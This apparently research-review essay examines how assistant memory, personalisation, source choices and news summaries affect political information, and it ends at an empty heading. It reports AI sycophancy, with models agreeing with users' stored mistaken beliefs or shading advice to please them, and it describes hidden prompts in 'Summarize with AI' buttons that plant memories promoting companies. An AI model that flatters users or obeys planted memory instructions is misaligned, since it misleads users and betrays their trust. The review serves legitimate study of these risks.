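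The two occupations tested whether models would guess a person's politics from their job. In the United States, professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups and real estate brokers among the most Republican. Neither memory had a significant effect. The estimated shift for brokers was to the left, and its interval rules out all but a tiny shift to the right. Models that respond to a stated party will not necessarily respond to a weak clue about one.

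The average increase of 6.3 points for misinformation describes none of the six models well. The three GPT models never cited the false articles, with or without the memory. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 24 per cent of answers without the memory and 54 per cent with it. Fable 5.1 went from 6 to 20 per cent and Sonnet 5.5 from 26 to 20, but neither change was significant. The memory combined distrust of the media with a theory about the election, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. Hagar also counted every citation, including any that criticised the claim, so Opus may have cited some false articles to warn the user against them, which might have been useful.

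The audit gives good evidence of tilt in the choice of sources, but it doesn't show that the answers omitted sources a voter should see, because Hagar did not specify which of the ten those were. It also couldn't measure reinforcement, since no voters read the answers. The tilt might be smaller in everyday use, because one relevant sentence is probably a weaker signal among dozens of others than on its own. It might also be larger, because the audit used fixed search results, whereas memory can sometimes influence the search itself when ChatGPT rewrites a question into queries.

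### The same topics for different reasons

An assistant can also tailor an answer to its user without changing the sources. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu looked for this in ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o. They invented two personas with opposing views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One held views typical of Republican voters and the other held views typical of Democratic voters, but neither persona named a party. The researchers entered the views through either the memory feature or custom instructions, a box in which users describe themselves. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account that used neither feature.

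The researchers found it harder than expected to get the views into ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT stored nothing when they just repeated the statements up to ten times. After the Democratic persona had discussed abortion over eight messages, ChatGPT saved that view, and it then saved the persona's support for diversity programmes at the first mention. The Republican persona sent 20 messages opposing those programmes and 10 expressing concern about vaccination, but ChatGPT saved neither view until the researchers explicitly told it to remember both. Because they made only one attempt per persona, the difference may be due to chance or phrasing. If it is typical, some opinions enter an assistant's memory more easily than others, and people whose opinions are saved less easily will get less personalised answers.

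The personas had no visible effect on which news stories ChatGPT chose, but they did affect its priorities and reasons. When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT recommended better education in all three memory-based versions, to teach national history and shared values for the Republican persona and to fund schools in underserved areas for the Democratic one. When asked for the world's three biggest problems, it put climate change and environmental damage first for the Democratic persona and the neutral account, and third for the Republican persona with memory. All versions agreed that voter registration was necessary, but the two Republican ones left out the problems with the current system, which citizens arguably need to know about.

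These answers suggest that ChatGPT generalised from opinions on guns and abortion to the environment and elections. Four partisan opinions are a much stronger clue to somebody's politics than an occupation is, which may be why Hagar found no such effect for professors and brokers.

The study was small, however, and mostly relied on one answer per question for each version, so it cannot separate the persona's influence from ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt. The researchers also measured word overlap, dividing the number of distinct words two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. The Republican persona's memory-based answers scored 0.24 against the Democratic persona's memory-based answers and 0.23 against the Republican persona's answers with custom instructions. By that measure, the same views entered in two ways produced answers about as different as opposite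 views did, so the evidence of tilt rests on the researchers' reading of the answers. The neutral answers were closer to the Democratic ones (0.31 and 0.32) than to the Republican ones (0.25 and 0.26), which would help explain why Hagar's Democratic memory had so little effect.

### Keeping the belief and losing the correction

Assistants sometimes side with users they have no memory of, and memory can make this more common. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal disputes, based on cases in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the narrator had done anything wrong.

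Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised the rate of such responses by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 30 per cent. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. For the three models that became more agreeable, supplying the full chats had a much smaller effect (12, 2 and 4 points), although the profile came entirely from those chats. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the facts about the student.

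A control test supports that suspicion. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised the agreement rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so some of the extra agreement did not depend on who the user was.

Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to describe a policy on each of ten political topics, such as immigration or taxes, and had the students rate on a four-point scale how closely each answer matched their own views. Access to a student's chats did not raise the ratings overall. Ratings rose only when the model could work out the student's politics. When the student judged the model's guess very accurate, the increase was about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini. This part of the study used the full chats, so it is only indirect evidence about stored memories. It also did not test whether the answers changed anyone's views.

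Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced the problem to a particular stage. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral dilemma, and passed them to three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. A model then received the stored memories with a question that it would get wrong if it relied on the belief. Among the questions the model had answered correctly without any context, the researchers counted how often it now gave the user's wrong answer.

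For GPT-5.2 on the moral dilemmas, this happened 5.7 per cent of the time when the model had the whole earlier conversation. When it had memories instead, the rate was 41.2 per cent with Mem0, 34.3 with MemOS and 18.1 with Zep. On science and medicine, the rate rose only from 1.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.7. A model seems to stick to a fact much more reliably than to a moral judgement, and many political questions are closer to moral judgements.

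The main cause appears to be what the systems store. They save short notes on what the user said and tend to drop the assistant's reply. Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken belief in the original conversation (43.7 per cent) or challenged it (42.1 per cent). Zep's fell from 24.8 per cent to 15.7 when the assistant had challenged the belief. When the user also accepted the correction, Mem0's dropped to 6.9 per cent. If the shopkeeper says that cycle lanes always kill trade and the assistant shows him evidence that they often don't, the system may store only his claim. The assistant's next answer could then start from the belief it had already corrected.

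Accurate beliefs had a similar effect. When the stored belief was right and the model had at first answered a moral dilemma wrongly, the model switched to the right answer in 72 to 87 per cent of cases. Memory of this kind passes on a user's knowledge as readily as their mistakes, so removing it altogether would also remove these corrections. Bensal and colleagues found that also storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced the sycophancy.

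### Five days with a personalised assistant

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial by a team at Google DeepMind, measured how a chatbot's memory affects its users, which none of the studies above did. The trial randomly assigned people to three versions of a chatbot. One version received summaries of the person's earlier sessions, another received a description based on a questionnaire, and the third received no personal information. The 992 people in the final sample each had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about relationships.

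Personalisation had no detectable effect on the main outcomes, which were whether people felt closer to the chatbot, relied on it too much, disclosed more about themselves, felt more comfortable asking it for advice or regretted what they had shared. People grew closer to the chatbot over the week, but at about the same rate in all three groups. They had noticed the personalisation, so the lack of effects was not because it was too faint to see.

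Secondary analyses found that after the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group was. The memory version had no stored details to use yet, so its instructions to personalise are a more likely cause than memory. These analyses also found that the number of personal details people disclosed grew faster over the week with the memory version. If that finding holds up, memory could create a feedback loop in which people disclose more and the system has more to store.

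The trial did not measure political opinions, so it cannot show whether memory reinforces them. But Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring arguments to the individual had a small effect compared with changing the model or its rhetorical strategy. The tilt in Hagar's audit was also much milder than in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, where chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme by giving them one-sided facts. A single answer shaped by memory is therefore unlikely to harden anyone's views much. It is unknown whether hundreds of such answers would. Researchers could find out by running the DeepMind trial for longer, with news questions in place of relationship advice, and surveying people's opinions before and after.

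### Whether serving a preference is a distortion

The largest effect in Hagar's audit is also the easiest to defend, because a person who says she likes to read Reuters may be glad to see it cited. Companies treat such responsiveness as a sign of quality. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's score for "preference adherence" rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent with its newer memory system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that ChatGPT should take a middle stance by default but that "you should be able to push it pretty far", according to CJR.

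A user can like a publisher without regarding it as the best evidence on every question. Suppose the shopkeeper likes his local paper. If he asks when the council will vote on the lane, citing the paper does no harm, since any source would give the same date. But if he asks whether cycle lanes hurt trade, and the assistant cites a column from the paper instead of a study of shops' takings, an unrelated preference has made the answer worse. It seems legitimate for an assistant to use a preference to choose between sources that support the same answer, but it seems a distortion to let the preference change the evidence behind the answer when the user hasn't asked for that. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of memory in language models, relies on a similar distinction. Its questions about sycophancy are objective and never ask for the user's point of view, so a model that echoes a stored belief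 cannot be doing so at the user's request.

A user's party label is a weaker reason to change the selection of sources than a publisher the user has named. "The user identifies as a Republican" includes no preference about sources, so a model that cites more right-leaning ones is relying on a guess about what Republicans want to read. This user may have turned to an assistant to find out what the other side thinks. The memory might give him a fairer selection if the models leaned left to begin with, but it would be better to correct the default for everyone, because memory corrects it only for users whose politics the system has stored.

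How a preference got into memory also matters. If the standard is what people would endorse on reflection, an assistant has more reason to act on an instruction to favour certain sources than on a remark made while writing a letter, and Dash and colleagues' figures suggest that most memories begin as remarks. If the standard is what citizens need, even an explicit instruction is harder to justify following. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individuals, but concedes that public debate needs some common information, which may erode if everyone's assistant selects and interprets the news differently.

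Some stored preferences do not come from the user. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies trying to plant memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Hidden prompts in the buttons instructed assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If a planted sentence works as well as the ones Hagar wrote, a company could get cited more often by storing a preference the user never expressed.

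## What assistants show or leave out for everyone alike

An assistant can also err in the opposite direction, by giving everyone much the same material. Suppose the planning officer and the shopkeeper each ask a new assistant, with nothing yet in its memory, "Do cycle lanes work?" They get nearly identical answers, which cover both streets where trade improved, evidence the shopkeeper might not have looked for, and streets where it fell, which the officer might not have looked for. Because the answer doesn't depend on who asked, it isn't tilted towards either of them, but anything it leaves out is missing for both.

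Shared omissions can harm a group in a way that individual omission rates don't measure. Suppose ten councillors will vote on the lane, and each relies on a source with a 30 per cent chance of leaving out a report on how the lane affects disabled drivers. If they read ten sources that err independently, the chance that nobody on the council sees the report is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten read the same answer from the same assistant, the chance is 30 per cent. Each councillor is equally likely to miss the report in both cases, but in the second no colleague has read a different source. Real newspapers copy one another, so the true difference would be smaller.

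### The Washington Post experiment

The Washington Post tested AI answers on its own readers before launching them publicly. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results for 37,561 people who searched the newspaper's site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. At each person's first search, the Post randomly assigned them to see either an ordinary list of articles (26,639 people) or the same kind of list with an AI answer above it (10,922 people). The AI answer summarised up to five articles from the Post's archive and linked to them.

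The researchers divided the archive into 58 topics using software that groups articles by content. They treated the 14 topics with the most readers in the ordinary group as shared information, the common ground that public debate needs.

| | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who saw something on a shared topic, in per cent | 36.9 | 55.4 |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
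| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics, in per cent | 40.7 | 36.7 |
| Effective number of topics, counting opened articles only | 4.58 | 4.61 |

The effective number of topics measures how widely a person's reading is spread. If *p* is the share of reading that goes to a topic, then

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where the sum runs over all topics. Somebody who divides their reading equally among four topics scores 4. Somebody who spends 70 per cent on one topic and 10 per cent on each of three others scores about 2.6, because the three small topics add little variety. The rise from 4.58 to 5.55 is therefore roughly like adding one more equally read topic.

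Readers had more in common and also ranged more widely because they saw more information overall. The amount of shared information per reader rose by 69 per cent, and the amount on the other 44 topics, which were less popular, rose by 95 per cent.

The answers themselves supplied 98 per cent of the increase in shared information. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, individual readers' range of topics did not detectably change. The result therefore depends on how much weight an answer is given. The study counted each answer as equal to an article, so answers made up 42 per cent of what their readers consumed, but only about 6 per cent of the words. When the researchers counted an answer as half an article, shared information rose by 35 per cent instead of 69, and the effective number of topics rose by 0.6 instead of 1.

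Some of the added breadth also comes from the method. The researchers inferred an answer's topics by averaging those of the articles it cited, so an answer based on five articles will usually seem to cover more topics than a single article does. Estimating topics from the answers' own text gave a far larger increase, of 4.2 topics. The researchers found an increase under every alternative they tried, but its size is uncertain.

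Another weakness of the comparison of individual readers is that it includes only people with at least two articles or answers. They made up 30 per cent of the ordinary group but 61 per cent of the other, because each answer counted towards the minimum. The people in the two samples may therefore differ in more than the search page they saw. The figures for shared information include everyone, so they avoid this problem. The two groups also differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the results.

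With AI answers, readers' total consumption of articles rose by about 6 per cent, despite the common worry that people will stop reading the articles behind the answers. Readers consumed 18 per cent less from articles per search but searched 29 per cent more often. The share of searches after which they next opened an article from the ordinary list fell from 53 to 32 per cent, while another 14 per cent of searches led to an article cited in the answer. The share that led straight to another search doubled to 22 per cent.

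The experiment is good evidence that AI answers can put more subjects in front of people without giving them less in common. It doesn't show that people saw more viewpoints, because an answer based on five articles against the cycle lane would count as the same topic as one based on articles on both sides. It also can't show what the answers left out of the articles they cited. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may drop qualifications or obscure disagreement. The Post's editors had already chosen everything in the archive, whereas an assistant that searches the whole web also has to choose between publishers.

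### Agents that choose for people

The Post's readers still decided what to search for and open. An AI agent, which acts on a person's behalf, can make those choices too. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects people's tastes, using old records of the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed.

For each person, the researchers drew 50 pairs of pages the person already followed and asked GPT-4o which page in each pair to follow next. A generic agent received no information about the person, while a personalised agent received the person's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. Since the person already followed both pages, any consistent departure from the random picks came from the agent.

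Both agents favoured popular pages, which made people's choices less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one. But the personalised agent did more to narrow the range of subjects each person followed, reducing it by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic one. An agent with no information about the planning officer might pick a famous singer for her, as it would for anybody, which makes her choices more like other people's. An agent with information about her might pick a third cycling page, which concentrates her choices on a subject she already follows.

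A second study compared agents' picks with those of people choosing for themselves. The 348 participants each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. The generic agent's picks were 2.2 standard deviations more mainstream than theirs. The personalised agent's picks were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own, so personalisation reversed the pull towards popular items. Personalisation also reduced variety again. Compared with random selection, the personalised agent reduced the spread across categories by 0.43 standard deviations and the generic agent by 0.12.

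Participants saw catalogues in random order or in an order chosen by a generic or personalised model. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. When people can see all the options and have time to browse, sorting may matter much less than letting the system choose. But a day's news, unlike a list of 150 films, is too long to browse.

These experiments concern tastes, and a person who follows fewer kinds of page has not necessarily become more prejudiced. But they do show that designers can't reduce sameness without a drawback. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* traces some of the sameness to training, in which companies commonly average the judgements of many raters. If 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone.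 The paper's remedy is personalisation, but Matz and colleagues' results suggest that this would make people somewhat less alike while narrowing each person's tastes.

### Which outlets the models favour

Assistants' shared defaults include preferences for particular news outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to pick one of three articles about the same event, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The models tended to pass over the right-leaning articles. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the text unchanged, the models selected articles with a right-leaning perspective if they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Most of the models, though not all, shared this preference.

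*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the citations that models generate, based on recent news articles labelled as left- or right-leaning. It warns that a few outlets may disproportionately shape what people see.

AI search systems rarely cite right-leaning news outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that left-leaning outlets received 26.3 per cent of news citations from Google's models, 23.6 per cent from Perplexity's and 14.5 per cent from OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3 and 1.2 per cent. Most of the remaining citations went to centrist outlets.

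Those figures aren't enough to tell whether the models are biased. The most frequently cited outlets also scored very highly for quality, and if raters give few right-leaning outlets high scores, a model that cites only highly rated sources will look partisan. The experiment with swapped names is better evidence because the text stayed the same. But an outlet's reputation is some evidence of a story's accuracy, so a model that ignored names altogether would lose useful information.

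Whether the imbalance is an omission depends on what readers should learn from the sources. A selection of highly rated sources may serve them well if the aim is to show the best-supported account of what happened. But if they should also learn what their political opponents think and why, a selection with 1 per cent right-leaning sources probably fails them. It probably also fails right-leaning readers, who may know their own side's conclusions but not its best reporting.

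An assistant that leans the same way for every user can still reinforce views. If it leans left for everybody, a liberal sees more material they agree with and might grow more certain of their views. Some Republicans may have grown more certain in this way on X, whose algorithm favoured conservative posts for everyone.

Assistants also differ in the sources they use. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election, and recorded over 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources, even when they answered the same question on the same day. GPT's most-used news outlet was the Associated Press, Claude's was Yahoo, Gemini's was the public broadcaster PBS, and Grok's was the New York Times.

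The models also differed in what they cited and searched for. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to candidates' own campaign sites. Claude hardly cited either, and over half its citations were to news. Claude searched for polls in 30 per cent of its answers but for the candidates' positions in only 6 per cent, while GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls. A voter who used only Claude might learn who was ahead without learning what the candidates would do, although a model can also describe positions from other searches or from its training.

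This counts against the idea that everyone who uses AI will read the same news. However, the answers differ less than the low overlap in sources suggests, because many sites report the same facts and Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles. In the councillors' case, using different assistants would help only if they left out different things.

Assistants from different companies can make the same mistake because they lack the same sources. In a study of a Japanese election, researchers asked five models from three companies which party various invented voters should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions, according to Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research center. The researchers attribute this to the models being able to read only part of the web. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*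 says that news organisations increasingly block AI companies' crawlers to protect their business, while some campaign sites stay open, and that the models treat those sites as neutral data. A voter who compared the assistants would have found that they agreed, and might have trusted the advice more.

### What summaries take out

An assistant that picks a good article may still leave out part of it when summarising it. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and had the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser summarise each one. A language model checked every sentence of the 41,331 summaries against the original article.

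The articles supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The other 14.7 per cent contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted, often background the assistant had added. Edge did best, with 88.3 per cent of sentences supported, and Chrome did worst, with 76.6 per cent. Summaries of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets did about equally well.

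The accuracy figures measure only what the summaries included. A summary consisting of one true sentence would score 100 per cent, however much it left out.

The changes in tone are more informative. Summaries were more neutral than the original for 28 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones, while about 95 per cent of neutral articles got neutral summaries. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56 per cent had less angry summaries. Some of this apparent calming may be rating error, since a neutral article that the rating model wrongly labelled as slanted would still tend to get a neutral summary. But such errors are unlikely to explain changes this large.

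The summaries did not treat the two American parties alike:

| Share of articles with a more neutral summary, in per cent | Favourable article | Hostile article |
|---|---|---|
| About Democrats | 34.9 | 33.3 |
| About Republicans | 41.2 | 22.6 |

A person who read only summaries would lose more of the praise for Republicans than of the criticism. The gap appeared in all three browsers and was widest in Edge, which softened 53 per cent of pro-Republican articles and 24 per cent of anti-Republican ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may simply reflect how the original articles expressed their views. For example, a summary would preserve criticism made through reported events better than praise made through adjectives. If so, readers would still get an imbalanced picture, but the model would have no political preference to correct.

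People who saw fewer hostile posts on X felt slightly warmer towards the other party, so calmer news might do some good. But a calmer summary can also be less informative. Suppose a columnist writes, "The council has betrayed every trader on this street, and we will lose a quarter of our customers." The summary reads, "Some traders have raised concerns about the lane." It drops the insult, which the officer doesn't need, and the estimate of lost customers, which her job requires her to consider. It also hides how strongly the traders feel, which a councillor facing an election would want to know. Each of these omissions would improve the summary's score for neutrality.

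The same thing can happen to disagreements. *AutoJourn* (2026) notes that summarisation systems typically merge competing viewpoints into one "neutral" account. It presents a system that writes a separate summary of each viewpoint as well as a merged one, so readers can see who holds which position. This would suit the planning officer, who has to log objections one by one, but the extra summaries would take longer to read, which partly defeats the purpose of a summary.

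### Whether assistants moderate opinion

Several writers argued in 2026 that this shared default is good for democracy. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who thinks social media shifted influence from experts to the public and language models "are a technocratising force" that shifts it back. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes diverging media, such as the printing press and social media, from converging media, such as American network television. Matthews counts assistants as converging because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context. For instance, when people on X asked Grok about a fatal shooting by an immigration agent, its answers contradicted many conservatives in the thread, even though Elon Musk's company makes Grok.

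Kotran (2026) argues in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that people who turn to a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed should end up with better sources and less from the political fringe. Many people now use chatbots to find information, and many of them used to get it from social media, which rewards engagement over accuracy. Chatbots answer what people ask, and Kotran says their makers need them to be accurate because their most important customers are businesses.

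The argument depends largely on people using assistants instead of political feeds. Kotran cites surveys by the Pew Research Center in which 42 per cent of American adults used chatbots to search for information, but those searches could be about anything, and Kotran's own examples include checking whether a cold remedy is safe with blood-pressure tablets. Somebody who asks a chatbot about tablets and still gets their politics from a feed has not moved towards the centre. To test the argument, researchers would need to know how much political scrolling people give up when they start using an assistant.

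In March 2026, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to estimate the effect of chatbots on opinion. According to James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, half of them with opinions taken from survey data, and discuss politics with leading chatbots. He then calculated each user's final opinion as 80 per cent of the starting opinion plus 20 per cent of the chatbot's position.

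Under that rule, if one user starts at 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, another starts at 9, and the chatbot gives both an answer at 5, the first user ends at 1.8 and the second at 8.2. The gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. Any two users who got the same answer would end up a fifth closer together, wherever they started. The simulation can show whether chatbots give moderate answers to people with strong views, and MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* reports that all the major models did cluster around mainstream positions. But the formula assumes that people move towards those answers, so the simulation can't show that they do.

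Rosen-Birch makes this objection too, and adds that the study Burn-Murdoch cited for the 20 per cent figure tested chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people. Rosen-Birch also says the analysis ignored sycophancy. Matthews thinks sycophancy is the main reason for doubt, but guesses that its extreme forms affect a minority of users after very long conversations.

An experiment with real people gives the argument better support. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a standard assistant made people's choices less polarised, even though sycophancy by itself made them more polarised. Only 2.4 per cent of the experts surveyed had predicted both results. Presumably the assistant's information reduced polarisation more than its sycophancy increased it. Participants also found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This conflicts with the earlier finding that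 people enjoy chatbots that validate their political views, so it is too soon to say whether competition between companies will favour sycophancy.

The participants also became more confident that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer and 0.12 in matters of taste. In the tasks with a right answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12. Using an assistant may therefore make people's choices more alike and make people more confident in them, which is good if the assistant is right but a problem if it has left out the same thing for everyone.

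Feelings can also change without opinions changing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked about politics with an AI that broke their expectations of partisans, for example by belonging to the other side but agreeing with them. They became less hostile to the other side, but their views on the issues did not change. According to the paper, such conversations may go against what users want, which would make them hard to sustain in a commercial product.

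*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, by the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026), presents a theoretical model of an AI adviser that knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well served. The adviser therefore has a reason to shade its advice towards what the user would like to believe, which challenges the premise that an assistant treats everyone alike.

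As a simplified example, suppose the lane is equally likely to hurt trade or leave it unharmed, and the shopkeeper would like to hear that he was right to oppose it. If the lane will hurt trade, his adviser says so. If it won't, the adviser still predicts harm half the time. The adviser therefore predicts harm in 75 cases out of 100 and is right in 50 of them. If the shopkeeper understands this, he will put the chance of harm at two in three when he hears the prediction. He isn't fooled, but he has learnt less than he could have from an honest adviser. If he simply believes the adviser, he will be certain of the harm. When the officer's adviser misleads in the opposite direction, two trusting users can end up disagreeing about a plain fact.

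Egorov and Sonin reach the same two conclusions in general form: sophisticated users learn less, and users who underestimate the incentive let their politics distort their factual beliefs. Their model is an objection to the moderation argument, since two people can't converge on an answer if the assistant gives each of them a different one. But the model doesn't measure how strong the incentive is, and the shading would disappear if companies gave no weight to pleasing the user. The audits of memory found real but mostly modest shading, so current assistants seem to fall between the two accounts. When they know little about the user, they are probably closer to giving everyone the same default answer.

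Moderation also has a drawback when the shared view is wrong. Williams concedes that expert opinion is often biased and mistaken and that assistants might reduce the diversity of ideas in society, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Matthews makes the same concession about television. In the mid-1960s, nine in ten of the American televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. These broadcast a narrow consensus, and viewers who all watched the same news had little chance of noticing what it left out. In 1961, CBS had fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation.

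The convergence may not last either. Conservatives and liberals might come to prefer different assistants, and companies train assistants partly on their users' feedback. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates this process with survey data and finds that it can make the models diverge. People would then choose an assistant much as they choose a newspaper, and get answers that suit their side even if the assistant had no information about them. A test of whether an assistant tilts its answers to suit each user would not detect this, because each assistant would still treat all its users alike.

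## AI-sorted inboxes and daily briefs

Feeds and search engines choose mainly among things written for the public, while an AI inbox chooses, unprompted, among messages sent to one person. This makes it the closest current product to the filter in PIM's warning, which concerns information "directed toward me". Google, OpenAI and Apple have each released such a product since 2025. A mistake by any of these products can hide a message that exists nowhere else.

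### What the products read

Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* describes Gmail's AI Inbox as a separate view with two parts. "Suggested to-dos" lists emails that need action, such as a bill and its due date, and "Topics to catch up on" summarises updates from several threads. Users can open the email behind an item and can still use the full inbox. According to TechCrunch's *Gmail debuts a personalized AI Inbox, AI Overviews in search, and more*, Blake Barnes, a vice-president of product at Google, called it a view "you can toggle in and out of".

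AI Inbox draws only on Gmail's "Primary" tab, so it leaves out any email that Gmail has already sorted into "Promotions" or "Social". It also skips whatever the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. If the planning officer mutes a thread because its author annoys her, that thread stays out of her to-dos. AI Inbox doesn't support attachments either, which could matter a good deal to her, since a formal objection may arrive as a letter attached to an email that says only "Please see attached". Losses at successive filters compound, so if tab sorting misplaces one important email in ten and AI Inbox misses one in five of the rest, she will see 72 per cent of her important emails.

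Gemini, Google's assistant, also writes a summary each morning from the user's Gmail, calendar and past Gemini chats, according to Google's *Daily Brief*. The summary opens with urgent tasks, then lists other dated items and ends with suggestions about long-term goals, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (2026). A menu beside each item shows its source.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes a feature that researched topics overnight and showed the results as cards the next morning. It chose topics from stored memories, past chats, ratings of earlier cards and, with the user's permission, Gmail and Google Calendar. It also added news, including subjects related to ones the user had explored, to balance personalisation with discovery. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was retiring Pulse and pointed users to scheduled tasks, standing instructions that ChatGPT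 carries out at set times. On most paid plans, a task can also respond to new Gmail messages from a given sender or with a given subject, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

Apple's priority notifications change only the order of alerts. According to Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad*, alerts that the device classifies as important appear at the top, and a swipe shows the rest. A separate mode, Reduce Interruptions, silences alerts it classifies as less important. Users can choose people and apps whose alerts should always get through.

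Most Gmail users cannot yet use AI Inbox. Google announced in May that it was extending the feature to American subscribers on its Plus and Pro plans (Kim, 2026, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*). Business customers began to receive it in October, but it still worked only in English and only in the United States, and personal accounts still needed a subscription (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). Daily Brief reaches more people because Google made it free to everyone in the United States in September (Droid Life, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini's Daily Brief a Free Feature*). Users have to turn on Gemini's memory and connect their Google apps first, and Google excludes work and school accounts.

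Some of these features are easier to turn off than others. Users can turn off Daily Brief on its own, and can turn off Apple's priority notifications entirely or app by app. Apple left those notifications off by default in the February 2025 test version, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.4 Adds Apple Intelligence Priority Notifications Feature* (2025). Users can hide AI Inbox with a checkbox, but Gemini still reads their mail. To stop that, they have to give up the smart features in all of Google's Workspace apps, as Hawkins (2026) complains in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*. Google's October announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026), offers administrators no control over AI Inbox, so a council with a legal duty to log objections could not use an administrator setting to remove it from its planners' screens.

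### Which messages count as important

Gmail has long ranked mail by its users' habits. Google's *Email Overload* (2010) introduced Priority Inbox, which put some messages under "Important and unread" and left others under "Everything else". It sorted them partly by whom the user emailed most and which messages she opened and answered.

AI Inbox still uses signals of that kind. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it identifies a user's "VIPs" from the people they email often, their contacts, and relationships it can infer from the text of messages. But it also considers what a message is about. Google's examples of items that should rise to the top are a bill due tomorrow and a dentist's reminder, which usually come from senders the user seldom emails. The announcement to businesses also emphasizes action items and deadlines.

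Google says that marking an item in Daily Brief complete, dismissing it, rating it or chatting about it helps Gemini personalise later briefs. This resembles the feedback loop in a recommender system. Apple says that it prioritises "important and time-sensitive" notifications, but does not explain how the device recognises them.

With a scheduled task in ChatGPT, the user writes the rule for what to include. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, includes a prompt from Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team, meant to replace Pulse. The prompt specifies four to six items that are "genuinely relevant today", starting with next steps on the user's recent projects. If ten emails matter that day, then however well the brief ranks them, it has to leave out at least four unless it combines some.

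### One critical note under two rules

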